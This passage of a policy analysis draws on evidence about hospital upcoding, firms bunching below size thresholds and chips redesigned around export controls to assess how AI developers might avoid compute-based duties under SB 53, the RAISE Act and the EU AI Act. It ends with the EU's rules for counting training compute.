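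Private hospitals kept most of the money. For every $100 in payments, the net worth of non-profits rose by about $85 and that of for-profits by about $100, a difference that could be due to chance. They put most of it into financial assets, and Duggan found no sign that either group spent it on buildings or equipment. Infant mortality did not fall faster in the areas where more Medicaid newborns had moved to private hospitals. He acknowledges that patients probably valued the wider choice of hospitals, and he could not rule out benefits to patients other than infants.

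The private hospitals admitted the patients that the state had offered to pay for and, as far as these data show, didn't falsify anything. The problem was therefore the design of the payments more than dishonesty. As in the multitask model, the state had rewarded one part of the task and hoped the hospitals would also do the other.

The result for non-profits is more surprising. Neither the legal ban on distributing profits to the people who control them nor any difference in motives had a visible effect on how they responded to the programme or used its money, even though many people expect those in charge of non-profits to be more public-spirited.

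### Billing codes

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group, which the hospital chooses. "Upcoding" means moving patients into groups for which Medicare pays more, and it ranges from careful record-keeping, through generous interpretation, to fraud. Upcoding resembles the reporting problem in AI law more closely than the Californian payments do, because the organisation that benefits from a classification also makes it.

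Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied pneumonia and respiratory infections, which doctors often find hard to tell apart. Hospitals were paid about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection than for pneumonia. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases that hospitals put in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit status.

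The last figure suggests that ownership itself matters, because the increase was largest where ownership had changed. But hospitals don't convert at random, and a hospital with a lot of unclaimed revenue might attract a for-profit buyer.

*Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) tested that possibility using a change in Medicare's payment rules. Many diagnoses had two codes, one of which paid more. Until 1988, hospitals used the higher-paying code for everyone over 69 and for younger patients with complications. Medicare then dropped the age rule, so that only complications counted, and recalculated the payments. The reward for recording a complication rose by about $550 per admission.

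Medicare pays a base amount multiplied by a weight for the diagnosis group. Dafny and Dranove defined a hospital's "room to upcode" as the increase in its average weight if it moved every patient in the lower-paying code of a pair to the higher-paying one. For example, if 30 percent of a hospital's patients are in the lower-paying codes, and the higher-paying ones have weights 0.2 higher, its room to upcode is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With an average weight of 1.14, which was typical in 1987, using all of that room would raise its Medicare revenue by about 5 percent. Hospitals' operating margins were typically below 2 percent at the time, so the extra revenue would have been significant.

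From 1989 to 1992, independent hospitals with more room to upcode were more likely to come under for-profit management. Most of those that did hired an outside company to run the hospital rather than selling it. Hospitals that switched then increased their upcoding more than similar hospitals that did not. Room to upcode did not predict a move to for-profit management before the rule changed, and it never predicted a move to a non-profit system.

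This is probably the most worrying finding in the hospital literature for a regulator, because it means that current managers' scruples offer limited protection. If a manager declines to use a loophole, somebody else may profit by replacing that manager. Dafny and Dranove also cite a for-profit chain that based managers' bonuses partly on how many complications their hospitals recorded, which directly rewarded managers for recording more.

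Competition can have a similar effect without a change of management. Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that non-profit hospitals in heavily for-profit markets were almost as likely to upcode as the for-profits around them. Duggan's follow-up on the Californian payments, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), found that non-profits behaved differently depending on how many for-profit hospitals were in their area. He attributes the difference to competition rather than tighter finances. The make-up of the non-profits' boards also varied in a way that fits a stronger interest in profit.

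These studies differ on whether non-profit status matters. In California, non-profits took the extra payments as readily as for-profits did, but they upcoded less. Dafny had earlier found that for-profits responded far more to the 1988 change than non-profits or government hospitals did. One explanation is that accepting a payment for treating a patient is plainly lawful, while upcoding can lead to a fraud case, and non-profits may have more public trust to lose. If so, a public-spirited structure restrains an organisation mainly when the conduct is close to dishonest. But for-profit chains also had better software and more specialised coding staff, so skill may explain part of the difference.

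Other evidence suggests that a profit motive is not enough to predict false reporting. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* compared hospitals acquired by private equity firms with others and found no evidence of systematic upcoding (billing for more serious conditions or costlier care than the facts support) after acquisition, even though these firms buy businesses to raise their returns. It also found that deaths among heart attack patients fell. The previous owners may already have used most of the room for upcoding, or enforcement may have made it less attractive.

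The largest sums involve private insurers. Older Americans can get Medicare directly from the government or through a private plan, and the government pays the plan more for enrollees with more serious recorded diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that people in private plans receive risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would in the public programme. If payments rose in proportion, a plan that would have received $10,000 for a person at the public programme's score would receive $600 to $1,600 more, even though the person was no sicker. They put the total excess public spending in the billions of dollars.

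This result doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the two programmes also pay differently. In the directly run programme, diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals, so nobody has much reason to record them all. Some of the difference may therefore come from real diagnoses that went unrecorded there. A public insurer with the same payment formula might have seen its scores rise too. The estimate shows how far recorded facts can move when the party that reports them is paid according to them.

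### Public bodies under environmental law

Konisky and Teodoro tested their prediction on two American environmental laws that apply to both public and private facilities. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants and 18 percent of the hospitals. Their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, each of which served at least 10,000 people. About 89 percent of the utilities were public. They compared facilities within the same state and year and adjusted for earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and features such as a utility's size and water source.

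| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Not complying with the Clean Air Act at some point in the year | About 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violator under the Clean Air Act | About 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations under the Safe Drinking Water Act | About 14 percent more | Yes |
| Monitoring and reporting violations under the same Act | About 29 percent more | Yes |
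| Any punitive measure after a Clean Air Act violation | About 1 percent less likely | No |
| Financial penalty after a Clean Air Act violation | About 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities violate these laws more often is fairly consistent, although the differences in air pollution are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air pollution analysis to every type of facility that must report to the federal government, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the wider group mixes very different kinds of facility. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier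 study of water utilities that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that the results of that study show several differences.

The claim that regulators punish public bodies less rests mainly on the results for financial penalties. Konisky and Teodoro also give some weight to the other two enforcement results because their data include nearly every recorded case. This reasonably answers worries about sampling, but a difference of three percentage points could still come from chance variation in which violations drew a formal response. On a cautious reading, public facilities were less likely to be fined, but the broader claim remains unproven.

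The 29 percent figure matters most for someone drafting a reporting duty. Monitoring violations typically occur when a utility doesn't take enough water samples, analyses them inadequately, reports a violation late or fails to tell the public about water quality. Whether a utility meets these duties depends far more on its management than on the condition of the local river. Public utilities neglected them more often than private ones, even though they had no shareholders who would profit from the neglect.

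These findings are compatible with the hospital evidence, because a missed water sample is usually a lapse and not a clever reading of the rules. Public bodies can be slow both to exploit a profitable rule and to meet a costly one, perhaps because the people in charge lack the money or the personal stake to change the organisation's behaviour. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a summary of the research, mentions stronger incentives and practical help as alternatives to privatisation. If a government laboratory trained a model large enough to fall under an AI law, its public status would be a poor reason to exempt it from reporting or inspection.

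### What this means for AI developers

A developer that avoids a reporting duty keeps the money it saves, just as California's private hospitals kept their payments. Drafters should therefore expect developers to study what each duty costs and to make lawful changes to training, release or reporting where these would reduce that cost. Penalties are also likely to have more effect on developers than on public bodies, because a fine reduces the owners' wealth rather than a city's water budget, and a regulator can restrict a product without cutting off an essential public service.

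Competition over release dates could push developers towards hasty or generous judgements. When a transparency report is due by deployment and a competitor is about to release something similar, a developer that spends another week on an ambiguous test result risks releasing second, and the staff who could resolve the result may also be preparing the launch. The non-profit hospitals in for-profit markets suggest that a careful developer's behaviour will depend partly on what its competitors are allowed to do. If a regulator tolerates weak reports from one company, careful reporting puts the others at a greater disadvantage.

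To recover the cost of upcoding, Medicare reduced the annual increase in payments to all hospitals, so honest hospitals lost money because others had upcoded. An AI regulator would similarly penalize honest developers if it responded to one developer's evasive report by requiring longer forms from every developer. Where the regulator can identify the company responsible, it should apply the extra scrutiny to that company.

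Investors may add to the pressure. A developer that needs outside money for its next training run has to explain its costs to potential investors, who can ask why it hasn't avoided a duty that a competitor has lawfully avoided. The comparison with the hospitals Dafny and Dranove studied is loose, because those hospitals could replace their managers by signing a contract with an outside firm, while a developer whose founders control the votes would be harder to change. Still, the comparison gives a regulator reason to pay attention when a developer changes its leadership or takes on a powerful new investor.

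Such changes matter more when the regulator has relied on informal understandings. Dafny and Dranove describe a give and take in which Medicare spent very little on enforcement and expected hospitals to follow burdensome rules, but listened to their concerns when it revised payments. New managers who had not been part of that relationship had less reason to honour it. The same could happen under SB 53. If a company tells the state how it interprets an unclear term, such as "extensively" using a model internally, the state should get the interpretation in writing so that it still holds after the people who agreed to it have left.

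Some of the ways ordinary firms avoid regulation work less well for AI firms. A company that moves its head office still has to meet its EU or New York duties if it keeps selling there. Splitting a company to get under California's revenue threshold is also harder, because affiliates count. Firms can still lobby and litigate, but doing so leaves a public record, while quietly reinterpreting a definition does not.

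Developers' control over technical information may be a bigger advantage than any of these. Researchers could detect upcoding because Medicare held billing records from thousands of hospitals in a common format, which made unusual patterns easy to see. AI developers keep the equivalent records themselves. Banks that calculate their own risk have a similar advantage over their supervisors. With so few AI developers to compare, the kind of statistical checks that exposed upcoding would also have few data points.

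A regulator shouldn't reduce its checks because a developer has a public purpose in its charter. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. It can pay profits to its owners, which a non-profit cannot, and even the stricter non-profit form did not stop Californian hospitals from pursuing the state's payments. The upcoding evidence does not rule out that such a structure might discourage outright dishonesty, particularly if the directors have the information and the power to overrule managers.

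Reputation and liability give firms reasons to comply, and the hospital evidence suggests that these can be strong. Silverman and Skinner report that upcoding dropped significantly after 1996 in response to bad publicity and lawsuits. In Dafny and Dranove's data, room to upcode stopped predicting a move to for-profit management after 1992, when the federal government began a large crackdown on Medicare fraud. Konisky and Teodoro cite research in which market losses after a violation sometimes exceeded the penalty. An AI developer whose customers rely on its safety assurances could suffer similar losses.

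These pressures work only if somebody discovers the misreporting, and they may weaken once a firm has started. Dafny and Dranove point out that a chain already upcoding at one hospital might expect little extra punishment for doing it at another. A developer that has concealed one incident could likewise expect little extra punishment for concealing the next, unless the law gives it some benefit for coming forward.

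Staff are one of the few sources of information that a developer's managers do not fully control. Like the nursing-home employees who tipped off inspectors, engineers who run a training cluster or study a model's behaviour know things that the paperwork leaves out, and some may care more about the risk than about the launch. They will put less pressure on the company if their pay depends heavily on its value, because they then share the owners' interest in a favourable report. A regulator that interviews staff should ask what they have seen and how the company pays them.

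## Setting a threshold that firms will try to stay under

Under SB 53, a developer just below the compute threshold has no duties, while one with an almost identical model just above it has several. Economists call such a point a notch, meaning a jump in the level of what someone can get, whereas a kink changes only the slope (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). An income tax that takes a larger share of each pound above £50,000 has a kink, so someone who earns £50,001 pays a few extra pence. If the tax instead took an extra £1,000 from everyone above £50,000, it would have a notch, and that person would be better off earning less.

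### How researchers measure the response

Suppose that duties costing €30,000 a year begin at 50 employees, and that each employee after the 49th would add €5,000 a year to a firm's profit. A firm that would otherwise employ 52 people gives up 3 × €5,000 = €15,000 by stopping at 49 but avoids €30,000 in duties, so it stops. A firm that would otherwise employ 60 would give up 11 × €5,000 = €55,000, so it grows and accepts the duties. A firm that would otherwise employ 55 loses €30,000 either way. We should therefore see more firms than normal at 49 employees, hardly any from 50 to 54, and a normal number above that.

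Researchers call the crowd of firms just below the notch bunching. They measure it by comparing the number of firms there with the number they would expect without the notch. They can estimate the expected number from the smooth curve that firms of other sizes follow, or from years when the rule was not in force. If they expect 40 firms at a headcount of 49 and observe 70, the 30 extra firms give an excess mass of 30 / 40 = 0.75. If those firms held back to stay below the notch, about 30 firms should also be missing from the sizes just above it.

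### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and a health and safety committee, share profits with workers, and send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on employment contracts. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) looked for the effects of these duties in tax records from 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million firms a year. Among manufacturers, they found a bulge in the number of firms starting at about 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and fewer firms than expected at every larger size.

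The shortage of larger firms matters most for their estimate. A fixed cost would produce a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a gap just above it, but would barely change the number of much larger firms. A shortage at every size above the threshold therefore suggests that the cost grows with each employee. They estimated that this cost was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Given how slowly French wages fall, they estimated the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, mostly through unemployment.

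*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that much of the bulge comes from firms under-reporting their headcount. Employers supply the headcount in the tax records themselves. When the researchers rebuilt each firm's headcount from social security records, which list every employee, the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms report the wrong number at any size, but the share reporting too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent near the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two. Some firms were more than 20 employees over and still reported 49.

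They risked very little by doing so. The declared headcount generally did not affect a firm's taxes, so the tax authority didn't check it and a false figure brought no fine. Most of the duties legally depended on a different measure, full-time equivalents, but employees and unions lacked the contract details needed to calculate it. The share of firms that had a works council, or had at least organised an election for one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount reached 50, but not when the reconstructed number of full-time equivalents reached 50.

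The two groups still disagree about how much the duties cost. Garicano and colleagues also got similar estimates from social security data, where the drop was less clear, because their method relies mainly on the shortage of larger firms. Askenazy and colleagues found signs that the threshold has only limited effects on firms' growth. But their evidence on misreporting is strong, and it means that most of the firms clustered below a threshold may really be above it. A regulator who finds such a cluster should compare the declared figures with records firms keep for another purpose, as these researchers did with payroll data.

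### Shares and cars

Some companies stay under a threshold by honestly changing the measured quantity without changing their underlying business. Many American rules for listed companies depend on "public float", the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu studied three such thresholds in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022). Companies below $25 million could disclose less from 1992, those below $75 million escaped an outside audit of their internal controls from 2002, and newly listed companies below $700 million got several exemptions from 2012. Companies bunched below each threshold only while its rule was in force, mainly by replacing shares with debt rather than changing their operations. Ewens and colleagues used this bunching to estimate that the rules cost the median company 4.1 percent of its market value, and Columbia Business School gives a later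 figure of 4.3 percent.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found much less bunching. At $75 million, it was modest, occurred mostly between 2003 and 2009, and was virtually absent from 2010 to 2015. The paper also warns that the amount of bunching alone doesn't show what a rule costs, because nobody can observe what companies pay to keep their float down. Modest bunching may mean that the duties cost little or that avoiding them costs a lot.

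Japanese carmakers changed their cars to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. Japan's target falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so adding a little weight can make a car's target much easier to meet. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) estimated that carmakers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash, and the paper roughly estimated the harm from the added weight at $1 billion a year.

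Lawmakers likewise don't care about training compute for its own sake. But while a carmaker responded by making its product worse for the policy's aim, a developer that trims a training run makes a slightly less capable model, which is probably slightly less dangerous. A compute threshold does more harm when the developer can regain the lost capability in a way the rule doesn't measure, which is roughly what happened with AI chips.

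### Chips built to fit the export limits

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence.

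Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same to the newer H100 and called the slowed version the H800. Approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications show what it changed and what it kept.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
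| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The A800 and H800 kept all the processing power that AI training uses. Slower links between chips hinder training when thousands of them work on one model, but skilled engineers can reduce the effect. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

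On 17 October 2023, the department dropped link speed from the test. The new rule used the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The department added density to stop buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips that each fell below it. Both the A800 and the H800 now needed licences.

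Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed below both limits that could have applied to it. At its density of about 2.9, the controls would have covered it if its TPP had been 2,400 or more, but its TPP was 2,368. At that TPP, they would have covered it only if its density had been 3.2 or more. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a model after training. The rule did not measure memory speed. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to allow AI work, she would control it the next day. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, when it introduced a requirement based on memory and link speed. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

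Nvidia said, correctly, that the A800 met the government's clear test for export, and companies rely on published limits to know what they may sell. The A800 was compatible with the rule's purpose if that was to slow Chinese developers a little while keeping some trade. If the purpose was to keep them from training frontier models, the A800 largely defeated it and would be a clear example of creative compliance. The later amendments suggest that officials wanted to prevent frontier training, but a company can't be expected to know how a rule will be amended.

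In January 2026 the government relaxed the controls on a much stronger chip, the H200, which has about the same processing score as the H100. It began reviewing licences for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Deccan Chronicle reports in *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The government was to take 25 percent of the sales. The conditions included third-party testing and a volume cap of half the sales to American customers, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 정부, 엔비디아 H200 中 수출 허용...군사 목적 외 가능*.

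In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

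Case-by-case review gives companies no threshold to design around, but it shifts the pressure to the officials who decide. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who allege that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes another gap, which let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries. The department issued a rule on this on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence for chips going to a data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about the power of 750 H100s. The limit applies to linked data centres together, which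 blocks the most obvious way to split an order. However, the rule gives customers a reason to stay just under the limit, and its exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online shops, gives them a reason to describe their work that way.

Regulators took about a year to respond to the first redesign and about 18 months to respond to the second, even though Nvidia advertised the chips and published their specifications. By contrast, a developer that shrinks a training run to stay under a threshold doesn't have to tell anyone.

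### The case for compute thresholds and the case against

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most careful case for using compute. They argue that the measure is practical to administer and hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, so it can avoid the rule only by giving up some of the capability that made the rule necessary.

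This argument depends heavily on the condition about design and method. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A developer that stopped just short of a threshold and then applied those techniques would lose very little capability, unless the rule also counted the compute used for them.

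Dean Ball made a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule based on their size works against that aim. But compute is a cost that AI developers already try to reduce, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. Ball thought regulators would have two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities while staying below it. If they left it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

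OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to support his view. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier and weaker GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published either figure. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more from extra training on a smaller model than from a larger initial run. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary. OpenAI is unlikely to have made this choice to avoid regulation, because no American threshold was in force when GPT-5 came out and both models were very probably above the EU's.

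Like other gains in efficiency, GPT-5 is a reason to revise the threshold from time to time, but it is weaker evidence that firms will game it. How much Ball's extra incentive matters depends on what the duties cost. Suppose they cost a developer $6 million a year, and each 10^25 operations cut from a planned run loses it $3 million a year in sales, net of savings on computing. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations would lose $3 million by trimming to the 10^26 threshold, which is less than the duties cost, so it would trim. One planning 1.5 × 10^26 would lose $15 million, so it would comply with the duties instead. If computing became so expensive that the net loss fell to $1 million per 10^25 operations, the second developer would lose only $5 million by trimming, so it would trim too.

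Developers at the frontier probably have little to gain from staying under a threshold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If a developer's planned compute grows at that rate and reaches the threshold this year, it would have to give up three quarters of the compute it planned for next year to stay there. Companies just behind the frontier have a stronger incentive, because they can sell a good model without having the best one. So do developers whose models no longer need more compute to improve.

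Critics of thresholds also need a workable alternative. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that if regulators dropped thresholds and judged every model by its dangerous abilities, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, including startups whose models plainly pose no such risk. It proposes that regulators use compute to choose which models to test, then use the results to set restrictions. Ball himself would still allow reporting requirements at frontier levels of compute, so the two sides are closer on reporting duties than their titles suggest.

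Transformer is less convincing when it dismisses concealment, arguing that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to the government because it might be caught. That may be true of a large false statement. But the French firms mostly left a few employees off a form that nobody checked, and a developer a few percent over the threshold could convince itself that its own omission was just as minor.

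### Why counting models won't show avoidance

Repeating the French exercise with AI models would be of little use for now in finding out whether developers avoid a threshold, because the counts would probably be too small. In the invented example of 40 expected firms and 70 observed, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because random variation around 40 is usually about six either way. With AI models, a researcher might expect two just below 10^26 in a given year and find four. The excess mass would be 1.0, higher than in the example, but if models appear independently of one another, chance alone would produce four or more about one time in seven.

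The researcher would also have to use outsiders' estimates, since many developers don't publish their compute. Errors in these estimates can hide the bulge and gap. When Garicano and colleagues increased the measurement error in their model, both spread out until they were almost impossible to see, although the firms' behaviour was the same. Developers' own figures would help, but the researcher would need them from developers below the threshold, who have no duty to supply them.

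There is also no stable earlier period to compare with. Ewens and colleagues could use years without a given rule as a baseline because the population of listed companies changed fairly slowly. AI training is growing so fast that the normal number of runs of a given size in 2024 is a poor guide to the number in 2027. A lack of bunching would therefore be poor evidence that a threshold works, and a small cluster would not reliably show that anyone had avoided it. Looking at individual runs would be more useful. If a run ends at 9.8 × 10^25 operations, the original training plan should show whether the developer meant to stop there.

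### Pressure on the number while lawmakers write it

Companies can also lobby to change the threshold before it applies to them, which may save them more than any later manoeuvre.

In 2025, the European Commission raised its proposed compute threshold for "general-purpose" models from 10^22 FLOP, in a working paper for public consultation, to 10^23, in the final guidelines in July. This threshold is separate from the 10^25 one for systemic risk and helps determine which providers have basic duties such as documentation. In the final guidelines, the Commission also considers whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). It dropped the idea of a legal presumption and called the two factors "an indicative criterion".

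The Commission gave a technical explanation for the figure. The Act's preamble treats models as general enough to count if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data, and the Commission said that 10^23 is roughly the compute needed to train such a model. That is a reasonable basis, though "a large amount" could also support other figures. Orrick notes that the final guidelines gave more examples of the models officials had examined when choosing the threshold. Other drafters should also publish such examples, because a list of models on each side of a proposed threshold shows who would gain if it moved.

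New York kept its compute figure but changed the second condition from spending to revenue. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Under the amended act, the heavier duties depend on revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that has spent $200 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have been fully covered by the first version but has only the lighter duties under the second. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

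Technology companies and trade groups had lobbied against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the final version as a common standard with California, which is a legitimate reason to use California's definitions. Both the lobbying and the wish for a common standard may have influenced the change, and we can't tell from the law's text which mattered more. When someone asks a drafter to change a trigger, the drafter can at least ask them which current or planned models would no longer be covered.

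Some of the pressure is against having any compute threshold. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Transformer quotes him asking whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on "the system's actual risks". A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

### Choosing the level and what goes with it

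A threshold that is too low wastes effort on harmless models, and one that is too high misses dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler admit that nobody knows enough about the risks at each level to fix the right number. Transformer suggests setting the threshold between generations, above the models that have already proved safe and below the next ones. Few developers would then naturally end up close to the line. Its example in 2024 was a threshold above GPT-4 and below what people expected GPT-5 to need, but GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Regulators should not rely on such forecasts for more than a year or so.

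Reducing the jump in duties at the threshold may do more good than finding the perfect place for it. If crossing the threshold brings only a notice and some tests, few developers will weaken a model to stay under it, and the more expensive duties can depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler favour roughly this arrangement because compute is too crude a measure to decide which safeguards a model needs. However, the arrangement would give developers more reason to influence the tests.

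A second trigger helps only if the law joins it to the first with "or". California's heavier duties apply only to developers that reach both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can escape them by staying below either figure. Under the old American rules for small listed companies, by contrast, a company lost its exemption only if either its float or its revenue exceeded $25 million for two years running. The two-year rule meant that a brief rise in the share price did not bring new duties.

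Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing the compute threshold with triggers based on test performance, to catch the most capable models, and number of users, to catch the most widely used. Neither can replace compute, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before release. Transformer mentions two other triggers that appeared in versions of SB 1047, which are spending and similarity in ability to models above the threshold. Transformer calls the similarity trigger "a bit of a fudge", but this trigger would catch a developer that reached the same ability with less compute.

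The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold deals with avoidance most directly. The criteria include a model's size, its test results and its number of users. But the Commission has to know that a model exists and what it can do, and providers do not have to notify it of models below the threshold. A law that gives a regulator this power should therefore also require developers to send a brief notice when a model reaches a lower threshold, perhaps a third of the main one. Developers can fairly object that they need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. The regulator could answer most of that objection by publishing its criteria, giving developers a chance to respond and allowing a reasonable period before new duties begin.

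Steady improvements in algorithms are a good reason to lower the threshold, but Heim and Koessler also give good reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers are fairly safe, or falling costs that bring in companies less able to afford the duties. A threshold that adjusted automatically, say to a tenth of the largest known training run, would rise as the largest runs grew and exempt models that were no less dangerous than before.

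The remaining choice is who can change the threshold. The EU Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can probably act faster, and the chip redesigns suggest that speed matters a lot, but a company then has only one body to persuade. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for each change, and the models the change would bring under the rules or exempt, would make such lobbying easier for outsiders to see.

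## Counting the training compute of a model

A developer can also get under a threshold without shrinking its model, by leaving some of the training compute out of the total. How much it can leave out depends on the counting rules. The EU's are the most detailed, and are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on this subject to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. The Commission's download page gives only the July 2025 date, so the firm may have made a mistake, but anyone relying on a particular paragraph should check for a newer text.

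### Two formulas

Providers may estimate compute in any way they like, and the Commission describes two common methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reached. For one of its reference models, the Commission took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, and got about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

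The other method starts from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the "forward pass", when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The "backward pass", which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

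D counts a token every time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's reference models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D was about 10 trillion. A developer that entered 61 billion would report less than 1 percent of the true figure.

The short formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, using all 600 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 15. The formula also leaves out work that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. In a footnote, the Commission treats this work as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Almost every large model meets that condition, including models trained on very long documents, where the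 omitted work can be considerable.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, which the American export rules do not. A developer using the hardware formula therefore has to enter the chip's peak speed at the precision it trained in. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If a developer trained in 8-bit and measured its utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but entered the 16-bit peak in the formula, it would report about half the compute it used.

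### What counts in the EU

"Training compute" has two meanings in the Commission's guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must count cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples because it thinks a complete list is impossible.

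| Work | In the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training (the large first run), fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
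| Training the larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller "student" learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses | No |
| Research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what staff learn | No |
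| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

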